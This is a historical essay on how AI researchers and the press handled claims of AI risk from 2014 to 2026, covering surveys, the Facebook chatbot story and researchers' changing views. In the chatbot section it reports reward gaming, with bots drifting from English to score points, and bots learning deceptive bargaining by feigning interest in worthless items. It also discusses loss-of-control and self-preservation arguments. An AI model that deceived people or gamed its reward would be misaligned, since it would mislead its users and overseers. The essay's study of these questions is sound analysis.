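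The reporters had exaggerated the letter, but they had some reason to connect it with extinction. Musk and Hawking had signed it, and the BBC described the institute as trying to prevent risks that could wipe out humanity. The organisers had also invited no reporters to the conference in Puerto Rico and would not release a full list of attendees, which made it harder to report what most of the researchers there thought.

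### Two meanings of "killer robots"

In February 2015 Fusion used the phrase "killer robots" in the headline of its interview with Andrew Ng about superintelligence, which Slate Star Codex quotes. That July more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers signed a different open letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The Conversation explained that people also call these weapons "killer robots", then mentioned that Musk, Hawking and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had recently warned about the dangers of AI to mankind, and that Wozniak thought robots would keep people as pets. The German broadcaster DW also moved from the weapons letter to Musk's fears for human existence, under the subheading "More dangerous than the atomic bomb?"

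The two subjects have little in common. A weapon can choose its own targets without being very intelligent, and it can kill people while working exactly as its owner intends. Journalists shared responsibility for the confusion with opponents of the weapons, who had named their coalition the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign's list of press coverage (2015) includes both Business Insider's "dire warning" about killer robots and a plain Computerworld headline about a ban on autonomous weapons.

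Matthew Rahtz, a newcomer to AI working in Zürich, wrote in *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle* (2017) that media hyperbole had long kept him from taking autonomous weapons seriously. He looked into them only for completeness while writing an essay, and found an argument he had never seen in the press, that an arms race would make such weapons cheap enough to reach the black market. He came to think that they were perhaps the most urgent problem in AI.

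### The Facebook chatbots

In the summer of 2017 newspapers around the world reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had invented their own language. The story began with a real experiment, in which Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (*Deal or No Deal*, 2017) trained programs to bargain over a few objects, such as two books, a hat and three balls. The objects were worth ten points in total to each program, but the two programs valued them differently and could not see each other's values. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

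The researchers first trained a program to imitate people, using 5,808 human negotiations. They then had it practise against a second program and rewarded it for the points it won. Good English earned no points, and when the researchers let both programs learn from the practice, the programs drifted away from it. To prevent this, the researchers stopped the second program from learning and regularly gave the first one more human dialogue to imitate. They mentioned the drift only in passing.

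Two fact-checking sites, BOOM in India and Snopes in the United States, traced what happened next.

- 14 June: Facebook describes the research in a blog post, and mentions that the programs "developed their own language for negotiating". *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017), a report by the news agency AFP, is mainly about bargaining.
- 16 June: Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) quotes an article in The Atlantic, whose writer had found a "buried line" about the drift and called it a glimpse of the future of language.
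- 14 July: The website Co.Design asks whether people should stop AI from inventing languages. It prints a sample of the programs' talk, including "balls have zero to me to me to me", and explains that they had no reward for sticking to English.
- 15 to 25 July: Musk tells American governors that AI is an existential risk. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, calls such talk "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replies that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject is limited.
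- 29 July: The website Inquisitr reuses the sample and compares the programs to Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.
- 30 July to 1 August: Other outlets report that Facebook has shut the system down. An Indian news agency takes the story from a site that had taken it from Inquisitr, and wrongly dates the experiment to just after the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg.

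By then the explanation about rewards had mostly disappeared. Gadgets 360 reported in *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* that the company acted because "things got out of hand". The Sun asked "Are machines taking over?", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017), and an Australian television channel called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency". At least one academic added to the alarm. McKay (2017), in *Negotiating chatbots fool users, invent language, raise fears of AI*, noted that a British tabloid had quoted a robotics professor as saying that similar technology "could be lethal" in military robots.

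Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" on 31 July. His colleague Mike Lewis told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The team wanted programs that could talk to people, so it stopped the runs that had drifted from English and changed the reward. Lewis said that if this counted as shutting down AI, every AI researcher did so whenever they stopped a job on a computer. Batra had already told Co.Design that the odd repetitions could work as shorthand, so saying "the" five times might mean wanting five copies of an object.

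Parts of the story were true. The programs drifted from English, Facebook itself had called the result a language, and the researchers ended those runs. But the newspapers invented the claim that the researchers acted out of fear. People were still sharing that claim four years later, with pictures of sinister robots, when *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (Sorokopud, 2021) corrected it.

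The comparison with Skynet also hid a real connection with AI risk. The researchers had rewarded the programs for scoring points but forgotten to reward them for using English, so their scores improved while their English deteriorated, much as Stuart Russell's argument would predict. Batra came close to saying this when he wrote, in a post quoted in Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible*, that such programs "will often find unintuitive ways to maximise" their reward. Lewis and colleagues had also found that the programs learned to deceive without being programmed to. They pretended to want a worthless object so that they could later give it up as a concession.

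When Snopes asked Lewis whether private languages were dangerous, he said no, because AI systems "are always trying to achieve the goals that were given to them by people". This is a good answer to somebody who fears a rebellion, but it doesn't address Russell's worry about the goals themselves.

### What the critics of the press wanted

Yann LeCun mainly wanted to protect the field from inflated expectations. In a February 2015 interview with IEEE Spectrum, excerpted in *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he said that his least favourite description of deep learning was "It works just like the brain." He thought this gave the method an aura of magic, which led to hype. AI had already gone through several winters, he said, "because people claimed things they couldn't deliver". His complaint was about excessive praise rather than killer robots, and journalists were not the only people who overpraised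 AI. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, told The Register in 2017 that large corporate laboratories were also to blame for "aggressively promoting their breakthroughs". Facebook, LeCun's employer, had just advertised for an editor to run campaigns about its advances in AI.

Russell wanted to correct the science, as he had in November 2014 when he complained that people answered only the bad arguments for worry. Yoshua Bengio had the same aim in his 2016 remark about self-programming viruses, as did Batra and Lewis in their corrections. But Russell hoped better-informed readers would worry about the right thing, while Lewis thought they had nothing to worry about.

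Toby Walsh considered autonomous weapons and the effect of automation on jobs more pressing than the prospect of AI capable of threatening society. In *Artificial Intelligence should benefit society, not create threats*, published on 16 January 2015, Walsh (2015) explained that he had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, but thought that such AI was probably still some way off. He wrote that researchers had been saying for the last 30 or 40 years that it would take another 30 or 40 years. He was organising a debate on a weapons ban at AAAI's conference that month. The science news site Phys.org added a photograph of a *Terminator* mural when it republished the article.

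These researchers would not have agreed on what good coverage looked like. Walsh would presumably have been happy with fewer articles about superintelligence, while Russell wanted the articles to be more accurate.

### How the caricature helped sceptics

*Rise of the Machines* (Littman, 2015), a shorter version of Littman's Live Science article, began with two "harrowing headlines" about the open letter and ended by rejecting "dread predictions of computers suddenly waking up and turning on us". Neither Bostrom nor Russell had predicted that, and it is much easier to refute than the idea of a machine that competently pursues the wrong objective. Littman's serious argument, about the limits of self-improvement, came between these passages, and a reader could easily finish the article believing that he had dealt with the whole argument for AI risk.

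In *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (December 2014), Oren Etzioni likewise listed Musk's and Hawking's warnings together with the films *Her* and *Transcendence*, then explained what was wrong with the "popular dystopian vision". TechCrunch's *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (April 2015) answered Wozniak with the reminder that the technology "isn't HAL or Skynet".

These writers may not have been avoiding the better argument, since many of their readers knew only the film version and needed to be told it was wrong. Musk had also encouraged that version by talking about demons. But correcting the public's misconception did not refute Russell's argument.

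Exaggerated coverage also made it easy to assume that anyone worried about AI expected disaster soon. Rahtz gives the example of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US Department of Defense. In January 2017 the group called claims of existential threats from AI "at best uninformed" and saw no present sign of a revolution in AGI. Rahtz replied that the concern had never depended on AGI being close.

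He feared that Terminator articles had made research on the risk look silly and put other AI researchers on the defensive. Talented people might then avoid the subject, and engineers might refuse to consider safer algorithms. He suggested grants and university courses to make the work respectable. His main evidence of defensiveness was a single remark by DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman, who had called it absurd to talk of a superintelligent machine making its own decisions.

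### Was the coverage mostly alarmist?

The best evidence from the period comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz, a former AAAI president. They collected more than three million New York Times articles from January 1986 to the middle of 2016 and extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated each paragraph's attitude to the future of AI on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked whether the paragraph mentioned particular hopes and concerns, such as better healthcare or the loss of human control.

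Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the thirty years. Both kinds became much more common after 2009, as did coverage of AI in general. But the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its 1980s level. Fear about jobs also rose sharply.

Both trends are possible because mentions of loss of control were rare at first. Suppose a newspaper prints 50 articles about AI in one year and 200 in a later year, and the share that mention loss of control rises from 2 to 6 percent. The number of such articles rises from 1 to 12, which any researcher would notice, but 94 percent of the coverage still doesn't mention the subject. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in the thirty years they studied.

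Even that figure is probably too high. The researchers counted a concern if just one of the three workers saw it, and when they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. Articles that mentioned a concern were also not necessarily alarmist. One of their examples is a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit their research, which was evidently about Horvitz's own, largely sceptical AAAI panel.

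The study is good evidence that the New York Times was not mostly alarmist, but it doesn't refute the researchers' complaints. They objected chiefly to headlines and pictures, whereas Fast and Horvitz rated paragraphs of text. A tabloid may have been very different from the New York Times, and the study ended a year before the chatbot story. To look for the same trend elsewhere, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on Reddit comments about AI from 2010 to 2015. Mentions of losing control became more common there too. This suggests the fear was growing among the public as well as in one newspaper, though it doesn't show whether the press caused it.

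Fast and Horvitz's results fit LeCun's complaint better than the complaints about *Terminator*. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites their study for the claim that optimistic portrayals in news and entertainment helped inflate people's expectations of AI. Fast and Horvitz did not measure readers' expectations, but they warned that public expectations could get too far ahead of the technology and end in disappointment.

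## Why so many researchers dismissed the claims

People on both sides explained their opponents' views by their motives. Oren Etzioni traced the fear of AI back to Frankenstein, and Stuart Russell suspected his colleagues of tribalism. These explanations don't show who was right, because people can believe something true for a bad reason. The head of a Facebook laboratory had an interest in saying that AI was safe, but the claim might still have been true. The source of a researcher's doubts does affect their value as evidence, however, because years of building AI systems can inform those doubts in a way that embarrassment about *Terminator* can't.

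### Daily experience of failure

Researchers saw AI fail all the time. At AAAI's conference in January 2015, Lynne Parker of the US National Science Foundation said that roboticists "know how far we are from getting anything that works reliably", according to CIO's *Scientists say AI fears unfounded, could hinder tech advances* (2015). She added that a machine could pick out a cat in a picture without understanding what a cat is. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio (2023) recalled that the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent compared with people that it was hard to feel threatened by them.

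Researchers had also seen machines pass supposed tests of intelligence without making much progress on other problems. Beating a human champion at chess had once looked like a great benchmark for AI, but the methods that won could not solve many other problems. Conitzer thought researchers had got used to concluding that the hard problems must lie elsewhere. He noted that deep learning fit this pattern less well, because related techniques had worked on speech, photographs, Atari games and Go. Most AI researchers had also dismissed the work that led to deep learning until a few stubborn people made it succeed. Their experience was therefore good evidence about the systems of 2015 but much weaker evidence about later ones.

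Many researchers also distrusted arguments that came without data. After Bostrom's talk in Phoenix in 2016, Thomas Dietterich doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea. In an essay in *Prospect*, Conitzer attributes this distrust partly to training. A typical AI course, including his own, spends a little time on puzzles such as Searle's Chinese room and then moves on to programs that play Connect Four. Researchers win their colleagues' respect with better algorithms, and hardly anyone presents philosophy at the main conferences. At a workshop during the Phoenix conference, Max Tegmark asked a panel that included Conitzer whether they would want a virtual assistant to be conscious, other things being equal, but nobody took up the question.

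Conitzer sympathised with this reluctance. He pointed out that the end of the century was as distant as the years before Alan Turing's founding paper of 1936, and he thought people could not predict that far ahead. But he also wrote that the people who knew most about AI "cannot be complacent".

Scientists are right to distrust speculation, but that distrust doesn't settle what precautions to take. Bengio illustrates this with Leo Szilard's recollection that in 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 percent. Even if both men accepted that estimate, they could disagree about what caution required. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and prepare for it. A researcher who told a reporter in 2015 that superintelligence was unproven was being cautious in Fermi's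 sense, while Russell was asking for Szilard's kind of caution.

### Russell's diagnosis of his colleagues

Russell gave GiveWell his own explanation in February 2014, before Bostrom's book came out and before Musk and Hawking made the subject famous. He listed five obstacles:

- The idea had long belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community, whose members usually lacked strong technical credentials.
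- Experts cared deeply about AI's benefits, and some took talk of risk as an attack on the field by people who were afraid of technology.
- Time spent on distant risks was time away from current projects.
- The field was large and fragmented, and no international body set guidelines for it.
- Nobody had a technical framework for studying the problem rigorously.

The last three reasons explain why researchers did not work on the risk, but not why some told reporters it was silly. People with no time for a subject usually ignore it, as Conitzer assumed most of the field did. Defensiveness and the association with science fiction better explain the public scorn.

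Russell thought the missing framework was the main obstacle. If so, interest should have grown once researchers had concrete problems to work on, as they did from 2016. There is some evidence that it did. In a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, 68 percent wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, compared with 47 percent in a similar 2016 survey, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). But the two surveys defined safety differently. The 2016 examples included research on long-term existential risks, while the 2019 definition was about making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Many researchers could support those goals without any interest in Bostrom's arguments.

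By 2019 Russell was less forgiving. The AI100 panel had said that superhuman robots were probably impossible, and in IEEE Spectrum he compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected that the main reason for such denials was "tribalism", an instinct to defend AI against what looked like attacks, and he found it odd to defend AI by saying it would never succeed.

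Russell's charge of tribalism is plausible, but he inferred the motive only from the absence of any argument in the report. The panel was writing about city life in 2030 and may just have written a careless sentence. The charge of tribalism also attacks people instead of their arguments, which was Russell's complaint in the same article about Etzioni's charge of Luddism.

### Fear of another AI winter

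Conitzer attributed the dismissals mainly to the AI winters, which had given the field a bad name. Some researchers, including many in machine learning, stopped calling their work AI. Those who kept the name mostly moved to narrower problems and learned to avoid anything outsiders might see as hype.

LeCun feared that talk of superintelligence would inflate expectations and end in disappointment, while Etzioni worried that alarm would slow research or cut off its funding. Etzioni told CIO that the warnings could "set AI back" if people took them literally. Conitzer mentions a proposal, made at a big scientific meeting in early 2016, to spend 10 percent of the AI research budget on studying AI's effects on society. He did not expect the proposal to improve researchers' opinion of the people raising the alarm, since money was already tight.

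There is some direct evidence that researchers worried about funding. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reports that after a paper discussed how somebody might build a dangerous AI on purpose, some senior researchers contacted the people who wrote it. They were concerned about how such work might affect AI's development and funding. Yampolskiy calls the wider attitude "Keep it quiet".

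*Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, examines how such motives might shape the debate. Baum distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a subject better, from politicised scepticism, which has some other aim, such as avoiding regulation. A person can have both motives at once. Baum thought that most doubts about superintelligence looked like honest debate, but he saw hints that some academics were protecting their field. They had reason to worry, because Britain's research council had slashed its support for AI after a critical report in 1973. He expected this motive to be weaker during a boom, when AI researchers could easily find jobs.

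Memories of the AI winters do not explain very well which researchers dismissed the risk. Russell, David McAllester and Jürgen Schmidhuber all began their careers in the 1980s and took the risk seriously, while Andrew Ng is much younger and did not. *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015) reports that Ng and LeCun both brought up the likelihood of another winter at a symposium in December 2015. They meant that research might stall for years or decades. If that forecast had been right, it would have been a good reason to think human-level AI was far away.

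### Whether researchers knew the argument

Yampolskiy sorts sceptics of AI risk into several types. Some are not AI researchers at all. Others have the wrong expertise, just as an expert on cement may not know where to put a building's emergency exits. Some have never read the literature on AI risk, some have met only weak versions of the argument, and some have a conflict of interest. He thinks education is the remedy, because it is "difficult for a sharp mind" to study the best work and remain unconvinced.

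Yampolskiy comes close to assuming that the sceptics are wrong, because he measures scepticism against the consensus of the AI safety community, most of whose members joined it because they were worried about AI risk. He also cites open letters as evidence of consensus, although LeCun and Etzioni, both sceptics, signed the January 2015 letter.

The best data on unfamiliarity come from Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, about two-thirds of them academics, and found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a badly behaved one, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop a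 drive to preserve itself.

Field also asked how well respondents knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The table shows the share who had never heard of each idea or had heard only its name.

| Idea | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem: getting AI to pursue what people value | 33% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising systems more capable than people | 58% |
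| Instrumental convergence: almost any objective makes survival and resources useful | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: AI should do what a wiser humanity would want | 77% |
| Logistic regression, a basic statistical method | 2% |
| Markov random fields, a more specialised one | 41% |

Most of these experts did not know the term "instrumental convergence", although it names the central step in Russell's and Omohundro's argument. Of those who knew it, 29 percent thought that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41 percent of those who did not. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement.

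The link is weak, though. The strongest correlation Field reports between knowing one of these terms and holding one of the tool beliefs is −0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in the answers. The causation could also run the other way, with people who are already worried learning the vocabulary. About a tenth of the respondents were professional safety researchers, and they alone could produce much of the gap. For example, 10 of 100 respondents might be safety researchers who all know the term and reject the tool view. If 20 of the other 90 know the term, and 40 percent hold the tool view both among those 20 and among the remaining 70, then 8 of the 30 people who know the term hold the tool view (27 percent), against 28 of the 70 who don't (40 percent), even though knowing the term changed nobody's mind. Field's safety researchers were less unanimous, so this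 probably isn't the whole explanation.

Respondents could also accept the idea without knowing its name, since 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AIs.

Field then tested whether reading a short text would change respondents' opinions. Each respondent read one of four texts, including an extract from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine" and, for comparison, a news article that did not mention AGI. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing, but their opinions hardly changed whichever one they read. Only 87 people reached this part, about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a small effect.

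A much longer exercise had a similar result. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger. The journalist Dylan Matthews, quoted by Ethical Psychology, concluded that a lack of information could not explain the disagreement, because if it did, "massive exposure" to new information and contrary opinions would have changed people's minds more. Most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters, so the result may not apply to AI researchers.

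All this is poor evidence about 2015, because only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and they did so after ChatGPT had made the subject famous. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that only 3 percent of machine-learning researchers in the 2019 survey said they were hearing of AI safety for the first time, but this meant safety in the broad sense. Many researchers in 2015 probably did not know the argument well, though this is harder to say of the best-known sceptics. Michael Littman had summarised Bostrom's book, and Etzioni had co-written a paper on AI safety in 1994. Bengio read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019, understood the argument, and still thought that AI research was on a good course.

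### Commercial interest

Ng worked for Baidu and LeCun for Facebook, and both companies stood to lose if governments restricted AI. Yampolskiy quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. He compares AI companies to tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. Baum makes the same comparison more cautiously. Starting in the 1950s, tobacco companies presented the science as unsettled so that governments would not regulate them. Baum saw no such campaign about superintelligence in 2018. He also cites a survey of 45 projects trying to build AGI, in which only two dismissed the risks.

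Working for a technology company did little to determine what researchers said at the December 2015 symposium. Ng, LeCun and Shane Legg of DeepMind sat on the same panel, and all three worked for large technology companies. Ng compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about the difficulties of travelling to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the Sun. LeCun said he did not want to talk about human-level intelligence because he didn't know what it meant. Conn reports that Legg called safety "both overblown and underemphasized" and urged researchers to prepare for advanced AI before they needed the answers. Google, which owned DeepMind, had as much to lose from regulation as Facebook, where LeCun worked. Mustafa Suleyman, who had founded DeepMind with Legg and shared his financial interests, held views closer to Ng's.

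Etzioni ran a non-profit institute, and Littman and Bengio were university professors, so none of the three had a company laboratory to protect. In 2025, Field also found only small differences between universities and industry in average agreement, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others overstate the catastrophic risks | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
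| AGI is too far away to worry about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

People in industry were more sceptical than academics about the size of the risk but less sceptical about the other three statements, including the one about safety work slowing progress, where a commercial motive should be most obvious. Only 18 people were from industry, so these gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. Commercial interest may have affected what companies chose to publicise, but it is a poor guide to which researchers were worried.

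### Bengio on why he looked away

In a 2023 essay, Bengio explained why he had not taken the danger seriously earlier. He began with reasons close to the arguments that Ng and Littman had made in public. He had thought that human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and that society would get large benefits long before then. He had also expected such AI to work quite differently from existing systems, so he thought nobody could design safety measures for it yet.

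He then gave a more personal reason. When he read Russell's book, he understood the argument intellectually but did not take in what it meant for his own career. He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He wrote that most people want to believe they do some good and find it painful to think their work may help cause a disaster, so they brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. In TIME's article *Yoshua Bengio*, he said the experience was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing you had been building a bomb.

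Bengio's account is valuable evidence because he was describing himself, whereas Russell and Yampolskiy were guessing about other people. But it is one man's memory, written after he had changed his mind, and people who change their minds may judge their old beliefs too harshly. Bengio also asked people with strong opinions on either side, himself included, to look for the emotions behind their certainty.

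Discomfort also can't explain why Bengio and Russell disagreed for so long. Russell had written the field's main textbook and had devoted as much of his life to AI as Bengio had.

### The same explanations for concern

Sceptics could explain their opponents' beliefs in much the same way. Most people who work on AI risk chose to, so their agreement is weak evidence. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came through a single Cambridge fellowship programme, which also supported the study. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about standard machine-learning methods. A sceptic would have about as much reason to say that people fear AI because they don't know how it works as Yampolskiy has to blame scepticism on ignorance.

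Donors had also made concern about AI risk more rewarding. Besides Musk's gift for safety research and the money pledged to OpenAI, a new centre on the future of intelligence received $15 million in 2015. Conitzer disclosed that he had one of the grants Musk funded, though his essay is more sympathetic to the sceptics than most. Russell raised the question in his 1994 textbook and Legg wrote about it in his doctoral thesis, long before there were grants to win, so money can't explain their interest, though it may have drawn other people into the subject.

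LeCun later alleged that the warnings, too, had a commercial motive. According to ITPro's *Who is Yann LeCun?*, he called them "fear mongering" meant to achieve "regulatory capture", or rules that suit established companies. Baum had also suggested that a company might voice concern to look responsible and escape regulation, as polluters advertise their love of nature. Newport recounts in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that in 2026 several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kinds of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. If commercial interest can explain both LeCun's reassurance and these employees' alarm, it explains little about why they disagree.

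The last of these explanations is that people enjoy stories about the end of the world. LeCun compared fear of extinction by AI to an "apocalyptic cult", according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*. Sonia Chernova, a roboticist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, told CIO that Americans joked about robots taking over the world when they heard what she did for a living, while people in Japan were pleased that she was helping. Films probably made some of the public more afraid, but they also embarrassed researchers, as Russell had said in 2014, and so made dismissing the claims more attractive.

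### What separated the two camps

The reasons researchers gave distinguish those who worried about AI risk from those who dismissed it better than most of the motives their critics alleged. Legg and McAllester were worried because they thought human-level AI was fairly likely within a few decades, while Ng and Brooks were unworried because they thought dangerous AI was probably centuries away. Timelines do not explain every disagreement, however. LeCun and Russell both spoke of decades, but differed mainly over whether ordinary engineering would catch a mistake in time.

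Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, found a similar pattern in later arguments. They used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into separate premises, and compared guests who had reached opposite conclusions. LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed about what AI could currently do, and both considered human extinction unacceptable, but they disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Disagreements about existential risk on the podcast mostly concerned forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and much less often values. Koçak and colleagues made no claim about why the guests said what they did.

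Someone whose career depends on AI may still find a distant date easier to believe because they want it to be true. Bengio thought roughly this had happened to him. A researcher's background doesn't determine their view either. Ng had written a paper on inverse reinforcement learning with Russell in 2000, so he knew the method that Russell later proposed as a remedy, but he still saw no useful work to do.

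Bengio's case is the closest thing to a test of these explanations. His job, his pride in his work and his knowledge of Russell's argument were much the same before and after ChatGPT appeared. But his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive changed from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, and his opinion of the danger changed with it. His forecast seems to have mattered more than his discomfort, though the discomfort may have delayed the change by some months.

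## How individual researchers moved, 2014 to 2017 and since

Most of the prominent researchers in this debate moved at least a little after 2014, and Bengio described his change of mind in the most detail. Some changed only their wording. Others changed their minds about what the field should work on, as Dietterich and Horvitz seemed to do when they cut a remark about science fiction and asked for more research on loss of control. A few, including Geoffrey Hinton, came to think the danger was much nearer. A change of tone or of research priorities is weak evidence that a researcher's estimate of the risk went up, because a softer tone may only be good manners and a researcher can support safety work while thinking disaster very unlikely.

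| | 2014–15 | 2016–17 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Nov 2014: a "more-than-infinitesimal" chance of disaster is enough to justify concern | 2016: superintelligence is more than 25 years away | June 2026: humanity is losing control of AI |
| Hinton | Nov 2015: no human-level AI before 2070 | 2016: AI will beat radiologists at reading scans within about five years | Nov 2026: superintelligence is closer than he ever believed |
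| Bengio | Jan 2015: AI may hit "a kind of wall" | Jan 2016: misuse is a bigger worry than a takeover | Nov 2026: "We're racing towards huge dangers" |
| Hassabis | Feb 2015: any danger is "many, many decades" away | Jan 2017: signs the Asilomar principles | Feb 2025: a race makes AI harder to keep safe, and time is short |
| Suleyman | June 2015: existential risk is "a real distraction" | Aug 2017: signs a letter to the UN about autonomous weapons | Nov 2025: nobody has a reassuring plan for containing superintelligence |
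| Horvitz | Oct 2015: loss of control needs study | July 2017: people who disagree should spell out how things could go wrong | Apr 2024: the next few decades may be a turning point for humanity |
| Dietterich | Mar 2015: the realistic dangers are mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks | Feb 2016: what experiment could test an intelligence explosion? | Nov 2018: high-risk AI needs highly reliable organisations around it |
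| Etzioni | Dec 2014: the fear confuses intelligence with autonomy | Nov 2016: apologises to Bostrom and asks for data | Feb 2020: watch for specific warning signs |
| LeCun | 2015: "we have to think about what we are doing" | 2016: a takeover would take many stupid mistakes | Oct 2026: a takeover is science fiction |
| Ng | Feb 2015: like worrying about overpopulation on Mars | Mar 2017: "a little bit like" that | Sept 2026: "much more science fiction than science" |
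| Brooks | Nov 2014: malevolent AI is "most likely, centuries" away | Sept 2017: the paper-clip machine is a "nutty fantasy" | Nov 2026: current methods may run out of steam, but nobody knows when |

Even Russell's warnings grew stronger. In 2014 he asked only that people take the possibility of disaster seriously. By June 2026 he was warning that people were already losing control of AI, according to *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026), a German news report.

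### Hinton: the same fear, a nearer date

Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped start the deep learning boom, told The New Yorker in November 2015 that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. He was still gloomy about it, because he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he carried on with the research, he said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The reporter asked whether people could control such a machine, and Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents. He said less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

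Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the risks. He told the New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. His new guess was 5 to 20 years. He changed his mind because of language models. A large model had at most about a trillion connections, compared with roughly 100 trillion in a human brain, yet it knew far more than any one person, so he suspected that its learning method was better than the brain's. Identical copies of a model could also learn from different data and share everything they learned, which people cannot do.

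Andrew Ng had already pointed out in 2015 that translation programs needed far more text than any person reads in a lifetime, which is an objection to the first of these reasons but not the second. A language model stores a great deal in few connections, but it also needs an enormous number of examples.

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control, the journalist Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*. He compared supervising it to asking a five-year-old to supervise "an extremely tough adult", and said that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. He had told The New Yorker almost exactly the same thing eleven years earlier. His view on control had hardly changed, although people often describe him as having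 reversed himself. He now expected superintelligence sooner, and so the problem mattered more to him.

His own account differs a little. He told the Toronto audience that he and his colleagues had assumed throughout their careers that networks smarter than people would be a good thing. That is hard to reconcile with his remarks in 2015, and it is a reason to trust statements made at the time over later memories.

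According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), Hinton also said in an October 2026 interview that companies should have to prove a frontier model safe before releasing it, as drug companies do with medicines. He said people might have only one or two years left to prepare, but he did not want AI to stop. He had recently discussed a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, which designed and ran the experiment in minutes instead of the week it would once have taken.

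### Bengio changed more than his date

In January 2016 Bengio doubted the argument as well as the timing. He told Knight that nobody had suddenly found "some magical recipe" and that machines were still very stupid. He said he used to think the field should be called artificial stupidity.

A year later Bengio signed the Asilomar principles, a list of 23 that the Future of Life Institute drew up after a conference in January 2017. Under one of them, efforts to deal with catastrophic or existential risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact", which somebody who thinks that impact is close to zero can comfortably sign. Another is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. That fits poorly with Bengio's suggestion in 2015 that AI might hit a wall, but he had raised this only as a possibility, so his signature is at most a sign of a small change in his views.

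Bengio's views moved most in 2023, after ChatGPT. That March he signed a public letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build advanced AI that is safe by design. It has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He told the newspaper that AI needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms. He had also wanted a collective response in 2016, but the problems he wanted it to address then were misuse and job losses.

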